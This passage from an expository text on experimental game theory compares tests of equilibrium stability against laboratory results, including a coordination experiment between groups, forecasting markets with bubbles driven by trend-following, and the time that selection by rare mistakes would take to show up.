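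Let M be the strength of the conflict between the groups and C the reward for matching one's own group, both in dollars per minute. The only equilibrium is for each group to split evenly between the targets. This is neutrally stable by the evolutionary criteria if C is zero, but strictly unstable for any positive C, because a group that leans towards one target makes that target more attractive to its own members.

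Six sessions with 120 people in total, two sessions per treatment, each ran for eight 40-second periods:

| Reward for matching | M | C | Unstable under logit if η is below | Average distance from equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.00 | 0 | Never unstable | 0.067 |
| Weak | 4.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.071 |
| Strong | 2.60 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0.226 |

Only the strong treatment had large deviations, and the weak treatment was statistically indistinguishable from the first. The evolutionary criteria had predicted that the weak and strong treatments would look alike and that both would differ from the first.

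The slope test explains the result once noise is included. If the share of attackers choosing target 1 rises by e, that target becomes 2Ce more attractive to other attackers, relative to target 2. Close to an even split, a logit reply moves by the payoff difference divided by 4η, which is Ce/(2η). The conflict between the groups only makes play rotate, so the real part of each eigenvalue is C/(2η). The equilibrium is therefore stable under gradual adjustment if η is above C/2.

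Stephenson estimated η at about 0.60, which is above the threshold of 0.10 in the weak treatment and below the threshold of 1.20 in the strong one. Since the estimate comes from the same sessions, the close fit is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. But the best-response dynamic, the logit dynamic and a third rule all predicted, without using any estimate, that deviations would be larger under stronger coordination.

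The subjects also violated an assumption of many of these models, that people switch only to actions that currently earn more. They switched to better actions more often than to worse ones, but they frequently switched to worse ones too. The best-response dynamic rules out switches to worse actions, while the logit dynamic allows them.

### Stable in theory, unstable in the laboratory

Noise made an equilibrium more stable than standard criteria suggest, but other habits can make one less stable. In *Adaptive Behavior in the Lab*, Hennequin, Hommes and colleagues (2025) studied markets where, as in asset markets, today's price depends on what people expect tomorrow's to be. In groups of six, 234 people forecast two prices for 50 periods. They didn't know the formulas, only whether higher forecasts of each price would raise or lower the two prices.

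Both prices had an equilibrium value of 13. The treatments differed in the eigenvalues of the map from forecasts to prices. Most learning theories predict convergence if every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value.

| Leading eigenvalue | Prediction of most learning theories | Average distance from equilibrium price | Standard deviation of prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7, real | Stable | 5% | 1.0 |
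| 0.7 in absolute value, complex | Stable | 1% | 0.3 |
| 0.95, real | Stable | 219% | 19.2 |
| 0.95 in absolute value, complex | Stable | 14% | 2.8 |
| 1.1, real | Unstable | – | 20.9 |

The figures exclude the first 10 periods, to leave time for learning. Prices swung almost as much with a real eigenvalue of 0.95 as with 1.1, although only 1.1 is unstable in theory. Hennequin and colleagues report the same pattern from earlier experiments on housing markets with one price, where prices were stable with an eigenvalue of 0.7 but went through large bubbles and crashes with 0.95. Bubbles also formed in earlier experiments with groups of up to 100 people, so a few eccentric individuals are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

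The cause seems to be that people follow trends. Suppose everyone forecasts the latest known price plus 1.2 times its latest change. With an eigenvalue of λ, a displacement then follows

eₜ = λ(2.2eₜ₋₁ − 1.2eₜ₋₂)

If λ is 0.7, the swings shrink by about 8% a period, and people who follow the trend still end up at equilibrium. If λ is 0.95, the swings grow by about 7% a period. When the price rises, people expect it to keep rising, and their expectations push it up further. This feedback is too strong for the market to correct.

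Hennequin and colleagues fitted a model in which people switch between forecasting rules according to how well the rules have done. The model predicts instability when the leading eigenvalue has a real part between about 0.85 and 1 and an imaginary part between −0.4 and 0.4. The exact borders of this region are uncertain because the model was fitted to only a few carefully chosen markets. The complex eigenvalue in the experiment had an absolute value of 0.95 and equal real and imaginary parts, about 0.67 each, so it lies outside the region. This is consistent with the much calmer prices in that experiment.

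### Which test predicts best

The slope test for gradual, noisy replies fits the results of these experiments better than the other tests do. Gradual adjustment fit behavior better than full jumps in the experiment by van Huyck and colleagues and in the cobweb market with α = −2. Adding noise helps explain the weak separation in Hawk–Dove, the effect of higher pay on Dumb, and the difference between weak and strong coordination. The exact versions of the test explain none of these three results.

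A disadvantage of the noisy test is that its result can depend on η. An experimenter who doesn't know η in advance can still make comparative predictions, such as greater instability when pay is higher or coordination is stronger.

The test's predictions of instability are more reliable than its predictions of stability. People moved away from the mixed equilibrium in two-population Hawk–Dove, and they stayed well away from equilibrium under strong coordination and in markets with an eigenvalue of 1.1. But most three-person cobweb markets with α = −4 didn't settle, and neither did asset markets with a real eigenvalue of 0.95, although gradual adjustment leads to equilibrium in both. People in those markets had to forecast others' forecasts, and some of their methods were destabilising. The test can be extended to trend-following, as in the example above, but only if we know that people follow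 trends.

### Choosing between stable equilibria

Most of these experiments compare a stable equilibrium with an unstable one, so they provide less evidence about the choice between all-Stag and all-Hare, which are both stable. The evidence on starting points in Hawk–Dove suggests that initial play and recent history strongly affect behavior over a few minutes. Stephenson also mentions a 1990 experiment by van Huyck and others in which pay depended on the group's lowest effort, and groups converged strongly on inefficient equilibria. This happened within a session, so the rare mistakes that stochastic stability relies on are an unlikely cause.

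Testing selection by rare mistakes would take much longer sessions. In the earlier example, ten stag hunters took on average about 14 rounds to leave all-Stag if they erred 10% of the time, 90 rounds at 5% and 8,800 at 1%. A session of 50 to 100 rounds could show this switch at the two higher rates, but not at the very low rates the theory is about.

Short sessions can still test assumptions about mistakes. Stephenson describes an experiment by Lim and Neary (2016) on coordination between groups with different preferences. People departed from the best reply less often when that reply paid more, which a fixed mistake rate can't explain. The payoffs to other actions made no difference, which the logit reply can't explain because it makes the chance of a mistake depend on how much the player loses by it.
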